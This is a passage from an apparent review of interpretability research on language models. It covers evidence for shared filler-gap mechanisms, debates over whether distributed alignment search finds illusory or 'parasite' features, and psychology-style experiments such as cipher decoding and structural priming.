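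In the single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the held-out constructions than on either control at every position from the filler to the verb. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average log odds-ratio at the verb was about 9. According to a regression, including the tested construction in training raised it by only about 0.5, which was not significant. At the filler, the average was about 2, and including the tested construction added 1.3. So the model seems to represent different constructions somewhat differently at first and to have largely merged these representations by the time it has to predict a gap.

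A match in animacy mattered more. Directions learned from sentences with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what", and vice versa, even within the same construction. At the verb, a match added about 4.3 points. No standard account of English filler-gap dependencies predicts this. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if the words also repeat. However, the animate and inanimate sentences often need different pronouns ("him" and "it"), so part of the effect may come from the predicted word rather than the filler.

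Boguraev and colleagues next learned directions from one construction at a time to see which constructions produced directions that worked on others, and which responded to directions learned from others. Directions from frequent constructions tended to work somewhat better on other constructions, and rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts responded well to directions from others. They suggest that the training data contains too few pseudo-clefts for a model to develop a mechanism for them, so it uses the one for questions.

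Relative clauses and topicalisation don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions but a poor source of transfer, and topicalisation is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but benefits much less. The proposed explanation is that both have little in common with the other constructions. This is plausible, since the regressions show more transfer between similar constructions. But the frequency count covers only six different constructions, and two of them are exceptions, so the effect of frequency is still mostly a hypothesis.

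Transfer was also weak between single-clause sentences and two-clause sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions from single-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", before any sign of a second clause. They largely failed at "said" and partly recovered by "liked". A linguist would expect one mechanism to carry the filler through both clauses.

### When a gap is blocked

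Linguists have held since the 1960s that a filler, such as "what", cannot come from only one of two verb phrases joined by "and". Such phrases are therefore called a kind of island, and the rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, and people's ratings of other examples range between these extremes. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) found correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between these ratings and the filler-gap measure of Wilcox and colleagues in 25 language models.

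Boguraev and Mahowald then learned directions from ordinary questions like "I saw what she got" and applied them to the joined phrases in three small models. The stronger a model's own filler-gap effect was for a phrase, the larger the intervention's effect. They conclude that the models handle these sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism but block it to varying degrees.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. Copying the model's whole final activation at the last word would produce a log odds-ratio exactly equal to the filler-gap measure, because both compare the same four probabilities. Almost any intervention that works will therefore have less effect where the model makes less of a distinction. The more informative result is that a direction from simple questions works on the acceptable joined phrases at all. Boguraev and Mahowald controlled for the flexibility of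 DAS by training a second direction on the same sentences with flipped labels and subtracting its effect.

Boguraev and Mahowald looked for what causes the blocking by learning directions that make the model treat an unacceptable phrase like an acceptable one. These directions had effects from the first verb on, although they had expected effects mainly at the second. In GPT-2, they also projected 100,000 snippets of ordinary text onto one such direction at the word "and". Snippets like "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable phrases, and ones like "meat and bread" fell near the unacceptable ones. This suggests that "and" has two uses for the model, one linking the steps of an event and one listing things. But most of the acceptable phrases have a first verb without an object, and they say they can't rule out that the direction tracks something of that kind. They propose testing the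 idea on people, for example through priming.

### Shared attention heads

A direction in the residual stream shows that information is present at a position, but not how it got there. Two constructions could produce similar activations through different components. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore patches individual attention heads and MLP blocks. It uses the same seven filler-gap constructions, with a much larger vocabulary and several possible next words, and adds eight constructions that license negative polarity items (NPIs).

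In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads stood out in all seven filler-gap constructions, particularly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero). Early MLP blocks process the filler, these heads move the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The control task, completing "Paris is the capital of", had a different pattern. The same three heads also stood out in twenty natural sentences with embedded questions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a pattern shared across the constructions.

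For NPIs, by contrast, the components that mattered after "No" differed from those that mattered after "if" or a superlative such as "fastest". Earlier researchers had concluded from probes that an LSTM handles all these contexts in the same way, by checking whether each one reverses inferences as negation does. Kumon and Yanaka found no sign of a common mechanism in their transformers. They suggest that licensing an NPI depends on the meaning of each licensing word as well as on sentence structure.

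If the three heads help the model process filler-gap dependencies, strengthening them should improve its scores on grammar tests that include such dependencies. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Scores on the filler-gap paradigms rose, except where they were already near the maximum. The result is more convincing because BLiMP also includes types of gap that were not used to find the heads. A comparison with three arbitrary heads would strengthen the evidence.

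Scores also rose for islands, binding, quantifiers and NPIs, and for agreement across a distractor, so the three heads probably carry several kinds of structural information. Boguraev and colleagues found that their filler-gap directions had little effect on agreement, but the two results could both be right because one head can move different information along different directions. For the same reason, finding the same heads in two constructions is weaker evidence for a shared filler-gap mechanism than finding the same direction, if the direction can be trusted.

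Kumon and Yanaka give a reason to doubt that it can. They repeated the experiment with DAS and tested the directions it learned on sentences with new words and new templates. The effects of DAS fell sharply, while activation patching gave nearly the same results as before. Training DAS for twice as many steps didn't change the overall pattern. DAS agreed better with patching when they applied it to the output of single attention heads instead of to the residual stream.

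### A model trained on a child's amount of text

Pythia learned from far more text than any person will ever read. *Filling in the Mechanisms* examines a model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture, trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by age 12. The training text includes children's speech, conversations, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. At 19 points in training, Desai and Nair compare main-clause questions with topicalisation, which hardly ever occurs in speech to children.

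For questions, the log odds-ratio was about 0.8 after one million tokens, 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. At that point, directions learned from one construction also worked on the other:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer was again stronger when animacy matched, but only by 0.7 points on average. Topicalisation's effect of 9.79 is striking because the construction must be rare in the model's training data. Either the model draws on other constructions, as Boguraev and colleagues propose, or DAS can produce a large effect without a mechanism specific to topicalisation.

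Desai and Nair argue that the model learns too slowly to be a good account of children. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, but the effect in the model is still weak after 10 million tokens, which is as much input as a child between 2 and 5 has received. They conclude that people need built-in biases specific to language. The timing is suggestive, but nobody knows what log odds-ratio corresponds to an infant's sensitivity. Their threshold for a strong effect, 8, is based on the scores that Pythia models received. The model also learns from text alone, without the sounds, sights and social contact that help a child.

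### Where the filler-gap experiments conflict

All three sets of experiments suggest that filler-gap constructions rely on some shared mechanism, in models ranging from the size of the smallest GPT-2 to 12 billion parameters. They differ on the direction of transfer, how reliable DAS is, and how the mechanism develops.

Boguraev and colleagues found that frequent constructions tend to be better sources of transfer, so Desai and Nair expected questions to transfer better to topicalisation than the reverse. They found the opposite. The scale of the scores doesn't explain this, because topicalisation directions keep 80% of their strength when applied to questions (7.82 out of 9.79), while question directions keep only 59% when applied to topicalisation. The two results may not conflict, since a construction can be a poor source for most others and still a good one for questions.

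The asymmetry could also come from the training sentences rather than the model. In Desai and Nair's questions, the filler is always "who" or "what", while the topicalised phrases use many different nouns. DAS can therefore learn a direction partly specific to the word "who" from the questions, but has to learn a more general one from the topicalised sentences. Training DAS on questions with more varied fillers, such as "which teacher" and "whose book", would test this. It is also uncertain how long the asymmetry lasts. Desai and Nair write in their discussion of training beyond 100 million tokens that the two directions of transfer become equal, but they write in a figure caption that the gap persists.

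The same concern applies to DAS more generally. Boguraev and colleagues tested their directions on new constructions, but the templates share many of their words and have the same order of parts. Their controls make it unlikely that the directions merely promote a full stop or the word "was", but don't rule out that the directions depend on the small vocabulary. Kumon and Yanaka show that this can happen, although they changed the words and the templates together, so it's unclear which change caused the failure. Patching avoids the problem of vocabulary-dependent directions, but it copies everything a head outputs. The evidence for shared heads is stronger than for a shared direction, though the shared direction would be more interesting if it worked on new words.

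The disagreement about development is probably the easiest to resolve. Arora and colleagues concluded from CausalGym that Pythia learns a filler-gap dependency in discrete stages. Kumon and Yanaka found that effects in the same model only grew during training, with embedded questions close to their final level by step 4,000 and pseudo-clefts still short of it at step 10,000, and Desai and Nair also found steady growth. But Arora and colleagues were describing the positions through which the information travels, while the others mainly measured the strength of the effect, which can grow smoothly while those positions change.

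The experiments also cover very different periods of training. Pythia processes about two million tokens per training step, so Kumon and Yanaka's earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000, comes after about two billion tokens. The effect Desai and Nair describe grows from almost nothing to strong within the equivalent of Pythia's first 50 steps.

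## What a successful intervention does and does not show

Suppose distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction at "author" that reliably turns "is" into "are". It is tempting to conclude that the model stores the subject's number along that direction and uses it to choose the verb. The main objection to this conclusion runs as follows:

1. DAS training favours whatever direction produces the source's answer after a swap. How the model normally arrives at its answer plays no part in the training.
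2. A direction needs two properties to succeed. The base and the source must have different values along it, since otherwise the swap changes nothing, and moving an activation along it must change the output.
3. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so one part of a direction may supply the first property and an unrelated part the second.
4. The swap then moves information from a part of the activation that the model ignores to a part that affects the output. The answer changes as predicted, but by a route that the model never uses when nobody intervenes.

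### DAS on an untrained network

*Interpretability at Scale* gave early evidence that this could happen. It applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits given in the instruction, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and "no" otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time. A small causal model that checks the lower and upper limits separately reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 86%. Two alternatives, one of which computes the midpoint between the limits, reached 70% and 72%.

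As a check, *Interpretability at Scale* repeated the search in the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. The IIA was between 0% and 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%, so the search did not find a comparison of prices in the random network. It did find directions that made this untrained network answer "yes" or "no", and others that made it produce "dog" or "give".

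The two networks differed on further tests. In Alpaca, a direction learned with one pair of price limits worked equally well with another pair (95%). IIA was still 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction or when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". The alignment from the random network fell to 0% on all of these tests and on a second network with different random weights. The random network is therefore a good reason to distrust raw scores, but it doesn't justify dismissing directions that pass such tests.

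### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a false route can arise with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also contains the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

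Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along different directions gives:

| Direction of the swap | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source has a larger component along this direction than the base only because of the first unit, but the swap also changes the second unit from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. Judged by output alone, this swap is as successful as the one on the third unit, although neither of the units it changes affects the output in normal operation.

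Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. DAS looked for this information in the MLP block of layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. An MLP block in this model computes 3,072 numbers and then condenses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. This allows a simple test, which is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap:

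| What the swap replaces | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Most of the effect in the MLP block depended on a part of the direction that can't influence anything by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model instead of misleading it. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a corresponding test (127.5%), and Makelov and colleagues take this direction to be a genuine representation. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where CausalGym and most of the grammar experiments apply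 DAS.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". The group includes the inventors of DAS and two of the three creators of CausalGym. They argue that some of the variation that inputs cause in a network's activations will nearly always fall in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good representation can have a disconnected part.

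Their example is the third unit of the same small network. Lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so that combined change is disconnected from the output. Removing the disconnected part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the test rejects the one unit that everyone agrees is genuine.

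This number depends on using a vector of length about 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary DAS swap, the result is 5 and the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network under either convention. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They base their argument on GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

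On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues got almost the same figures, an IIA of 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. But they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other measure can reach about 50% without any answer changing, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

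Both points are reasonable, but the reply is a weaker defense of experiments on grammar than of those that report IIA, because CausalGym's log odds-ratio also measures a shift in preference.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each DAS direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues sensibly recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

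### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation to line up a variable with part of an activation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any network is a perfect match for any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

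- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

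Roughly, each input has its own activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and itself compute what the algorithm would do. Every output has some activation that produces it, so the map can then turn the result of each swap into an activation that gives the required answer.

The second and third assumptions are the least certain. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic, and cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

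They also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks so that an activation could be converted back after the swap. One experiment repeated the original DAS study on whether two pairs of objects match. With linear maps, IIA for the matching pairs dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps this information. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated map also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network.

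The other experiment used Pythia models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised variable records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, since an untrained model doesn't solve the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but the largest map had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint.

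However, the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new sentences. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned maps failed. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof's map as extreme overfitting.

The theorem does not apply to linear maps, because it requires maps of unlimited complexity. In the experiment with names, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as one would hope. But it was sometimes higher than that accuracy, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer itself. A linear map can also miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. The dilemma in the title is that a simple map may miss real structure, a complicated one may add structure that the model lacks, and nobody has a principled way to choose between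 them.

### A linear map can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that keeping the map linear does not solve the problem. They tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which the gender of the subject determines the number of the verb. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would be followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". No competent model follows this rule, but they found interventions that made the one-billion-parameter Pythia model appear to follow it.

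Their map is slightly more flexible than a rotation. After rotating the activation, it can also stretch and skew two of the dimensions. A swap then has the form

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \big((\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b}) \cdot \mathbf{r}\big)\,\mathbf{w} \qquad \text{with } \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{w} = 1$$

The vector **r** measures the difference between source and base, and **w** is the direction of the change. In ordinary DAS, **r** and **w** are the same unit vector. Here they can differ, so the map can measure a difference in gender but change number.

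As an invented example, suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb is plural if the second number is positive. The base subject is "man" and the source subject is "woman". Both are singular, so the base is (−1, −1) and the source is (1, −1). Ordinary DAS comes closest to making the verb plural with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which gives (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". Reading along **r** = (1, 0.25) and writing along **w** = (0, 4) gives (−1, 7), which makes the verb plural. The swap has used a difference in gender to change the verb's number, although gender has no effect on verb number in the model.

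Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a feature like this a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The example also shows why a rotation isn't always safe. If the second number were −0.5 instead of −1, the diagonal direction would be enough. In the actual experiment, rotations had some effect but didn't work consistently. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which rotations can also produce parasite features.

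It is harder to argue here that such effects are simply facts about the network's geometry. The model has both directions, but it would be false to say that it uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so it is harmless in itself. The same study found a more worrying case in addition. Ordinary DAS had failed to locate the carried digit in Llama 3.1, while the more flexible map located it with high accuracy. But when the experimenters removed the two dimensions involved, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for removed dimensions, so this doesn't prove that these two are unused, but it is strong evidence against the obvious interpretation of a high IIA. The same doubt applies to the gains from non-linear methods in the BlackboxNLP competition.

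A plot of the two dimensions showed another warning sign. The researchers moved activations to points across this plane and recorded how the output changed. For gender and the carried digit, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

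### Checks that researchers have tried

Control tasks have been used the longest, and accounting for CausalGym's control task reversed the ranking of DAS and probes in larger models. A false rule like the one about gender is a useful addition because the model does represent both the input property and the output that the rule combines.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) combines several such checks in a study of how models keep the different situations a text describes separate. It restricts DAS to a linear subspace, measures what random subspaces and a simpler replacement achieve, and counts only the effect above that level. It also looks for a double dissociation, in which one intervention affects one ability but not a second, and another intervention does the reverse. Psychologists use this pattern to separate two abilities, and an overfitted direction would be unlikely to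 produce it.

Tests on new words and templates are probably the most useful check so far. They exposed the untrained LLaMA model and the non-linear maps that depended on particular names, and Kumon and Yanaka used them to show that the effects of DAS can drop sharply on filler-gap sentences. But these tests catch only overfitting, and the parasite features worked even on held-out sentences. New nouns might not expose the gender rule either, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" may well separate "king" from "queen".

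Removing the subspace catches a different kind of error, as the carried digit shows, but only if the model can already do the task. The model can't apply the gender rule, so there is no normal performance for the removal to damage.

Li and colleagues address another problem, that a hypothesis may hold for only some inputs. They first discard inputs that the model gets wrong, so that a failed swap doesn't merely reflect a failure at the task. They then group the remaining inputs by which swaps succeed, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The classifier is important because anyone can improve a score by keeping only the examples that worked. If it succeeds on new inputs, the boundary between the groups is at least systematic.

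After finding "A and B" in the network that computes "(A and B) or C", they applied the method again to a location that matched "A and B" imperfectly, which revealed A as a separate variable. Li and colleagues have tried the method on logic, factual recall, and keeping track of which items belong together. It is a good way to improve an incomplete hypothesis, but it isn't designed to detect a parasite feature, which could pass every swap on every input.

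### Stating the claim more carefully

In a position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these disputes come from claims that are stronger than the evidence. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

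| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes refusal | Intervening here has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompts |
| A change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

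They ask researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class). For a DAS experiment on agreement, the estimand might be the average log odds-ratio on certain templates, and the interventions might be swaps along one direction at the subject. The equivalence class would include a variable for the subject's number, a variable for the first noun's number, and a parasite feature.

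This would make papers easier to compare and show which experiment to run next. For instance, sentences like "Near the senators, the author is waiting" would distinguish the first two hypotheses. But stating a claim precisely doesn't test it, so the other checks are still needed.

### Limits from linguistic theory

Salhan and Voudouris propose supplying the missing limits on alignment maps by allowing only maps that are consistent with known linguistic rules. Their position paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concentrates on phonology (the sound patterns of a language) and morphology (how words are built from parts), where linguists have worked out many such rules in detail.

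One example is nasal assimilation in Turkish, in which "n" takes on the place of articulation of the next consonant. The "n" stays the same before "d", so "sen" plus "de" gives "sende". Before "g", which is formed at the back of the mouth, it becomes "ŋ", the sound at the end of "sing", so "sen" plus "ge" gives "seŋge". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge" instead of "seŋge", and forcing it on should produce "seŋde" instead of "sende".

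These are good predictions because they specify which wrong form each intervention should produce. If a model produced other errors, or none, that would be evidence against the hypothesis about that feature.

A second example is vowel harmony, which makes a suffix's vowels match the stem's. Turning the harmony feature on or off in "kitapta" should leave the word unchanged but alter a specific internal variable. This prediction is much harder to test because a researcher would first need a reliable way to find that variable.

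Salhan and Voudouris also propose tests of whether a feature is necessary and sufficient, and a measure of how locally a model stores it. They report no experiments, so they haven't shown that linguistic limits would lead to more reliable findings.

The limits would exclude the rule about gender and verb number, which no linguist would accept for English, but not a parasite feature that imitates a real rule, because the real rule is a sensible hypothesis, as carrying a digit is for addition. They might also keep researchers from finding something true about a model. Boguraev and colleagues found that filler-gap directions depend partly on whether the filler is animate. Standard accounts of English don't predict this, so a map restricted to those accounts could have missed it. Linguistic theory may therefore be more useful for choosing hypotheses and predicting specific errors than for deciding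 in advance what a model can represent.

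## Experiments adapted from cognitive psychology

Cognitive psychology, like linguistic theory, is a source of hypotheses about models. Psychologists use the mistakes made in controlled experiments to infer how people remember and reason, and researchers now give adapted versions of these experiments to language models.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is about the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level is about the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level is about their physical realisation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare them to aerodynamics, the different ways birds flap and soar, and muscles and feathers. They match research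 tools to each level:

| Level | Tools for studying people | Tools for studying language models |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Comparison with an ideal solution | Analysis of the training task, comparison with the rules of probability |
| Algorithmic | Reaction times, errors, similarity ratings | Errors, similarity ratings, word associations |
| Implementation | Brain recordings, switching neurons on and off | Activation patching, sparse autoencoders |

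One test at the computational level uses probability theory as the ideal. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6, wind at 0.5, both at 0.4 and at least one at 0.8. The sum is −0.1, so the four judgments can't all be right. The sums from GPT-4's judgments differed from zero systematically, much as people's do. This result identifies an error that needs explaining, but doesn't show what inside the model produces it.

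To study how people represent pitch, psychologists ask them how similar two musical notes sound, then use multidimensional scaling to arrange the notes so that similar ones are close together. The notes form a helix. Similarity falls as notes get further apart in pitch but rises again at the octave, so each octave forms one turn. GPT-3's ratings also produced a helix, although it had learned from text alone. But people often write that notes an octave apart sound alike, and GPT-3 could have based its ratings on that, so the ratings don't show that its activations are arranged in a helix.

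An example at the implementation level is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Petrov" followed "Inspector" earlier, the head finds that place when "Inspector" appears again and makes "Petrov" more probable. Ku and colleagues compare activation patching, which is used to find such components, to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control particular neurons with light.

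Neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Causal abstraction connects the two explicitly, because its small causal model is a proposed algorithm and its alignment map specifies where the network carries it out.

### Predicting errors from the training task

Rational analysis, a method from the psychologist John Anderson, predicts a system's behaviour from the problem it adapted to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds they have buried, while scrub jays depend on buried seeds much less. Nutcrackers should therefore have better spatial memory, and experiments confirm that they do.

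McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Since these models learn mainly by predicting internet text, they should do better when a task is common in that text and when the correct answer is probable text. This should hold even for tasks where probability ought not to matter, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places.

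The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other message and the second factor makes no difference. A trained network is unlikely to be that certain. Take a coded sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl", and suppose the network's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as probable in that sentence, it wins by 10 to 0.9. (These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.)

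To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then very improbable ones by shuffling the words in those versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

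Familiarity could also explain this, since a model will have seen the coded forms of common phrases more often. But familiarity should help just as much when the model encodes a sentence rather than decoding one, and the gap in encoding was smaller, with accuracy of 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. This suggests that the probability of the answer has its own effect on accuracy, although low accuracy also leaves less room for a gap.

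GPT-4's accuracy depended even more on how common the task was. It decoded 82% of the sentences when each letter was shifted by 1, 76% when the shift was 3 (the one Julius Caesar used), and 2% when the shift was 2. The procedure is no harder with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3, but a shift of 2 is much rarer in web text. Similarly, GPT-4 got 33% right when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

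These results are for 2023 models that had to answer without working through the steps. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some versions of such tasks will be harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, are a good test of that narrower claim. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher was far higher, but still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

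The difference in performance between common and rare tasks largely disappeared at first, perhaps because o1-preview was close to perfect on both. Some of the difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i".

They also counted the tokens the model generated before answering. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but using the second letters took far more tokens. Like reading time in people, token count can reveal a difference in difficulty when accuracy doesn't. Counting tokens will be useful with current models if they no longer make mistakes on such tasks.

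Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used ciphers to study contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every text made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu conclude that the model had memorised the coded forms of English words. The result also fits the Bayesian argument, because nonsense is improbable text. But memorisation better explains the encoding results, where GPT-4o scored 64% on English words and 4% on nonsense even though the correct answer looked like gibberish in both cases.

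When two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were tested on nonsense words, their written reasoning kept returning to the objection that the decoded text wasn't English. QwQ-32B often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its one test item correctly but failed in all five attempts to encode the same words. One item is very little evidence about accuracy, but the written reasoning shows the models' bias towards probable text unusually directly.

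### Structural priming

Rational analysis predicts errors but doesn't describe how a model represents a sentence, which structural priming is meant to reveal. After "The boy threw the ball to the dog", people are more likely to say "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". The two sentences about the lawyer have the same meaning and nearly the same words, so psycholinguists infer that people represent the structure separately from the words.

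In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) primed 75 LSTMs by training them further on 20 sentences with the same structure. They then measured how much surprisal fell on 50 new sentences that shared no nouns or verbs with the first 20. If training on structure X lowers surprisal for structure Y, the network presumably represents the two as similar. Surprisal tends to fall more for sentences that were initially more surprising, so they corrected for that.

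One priming study compared five kinds of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee", with sentences that joined two verb phrases with "and". Each structure primed itself most strongly, and relative clauses primed one another more than they primed the sentences with "and". This looks like a hierarchy that linguists would recognise, in which the different kinds of relative clause form one group.

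But networks with no previous training gave the same result for the family as a whole. They had seen only the 20 priming sentences, so they can't have had a general representation of relative clauses. Prasad and colleagues suggest that they relied on the word "and", which appeared in all the other sentences and in none of the relative clauses. For narrower classes, such as a single type of relative clause, previous training did strengthen the effect, so those results may reflect something more abstract.

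Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, found that even more of the effect could arise without syntax. They ran the test on n-gram models and on LSTMs primed with scrambled sentences. In both cases, six of the seven structures still primed themselves more than they primed the others. The difference was statistically significant for all six with the scrambled sentences and for five with the n-gram models. The effects were smaller than in the original experiment, but nobody had said in advance how large an effect had to be to count as evidence of syntax.

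Later work on transformers primes the model with text in its context and leaves its weights alone. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, put a prime before a target sentence T and compare two primes with the same content but different structures. If P_X has the same structure as the target and P_Y has the alternative, the priming effect is

$$\text{PE} = \log P(T \mid P_X) - \log P(T \mid P_Y)$$

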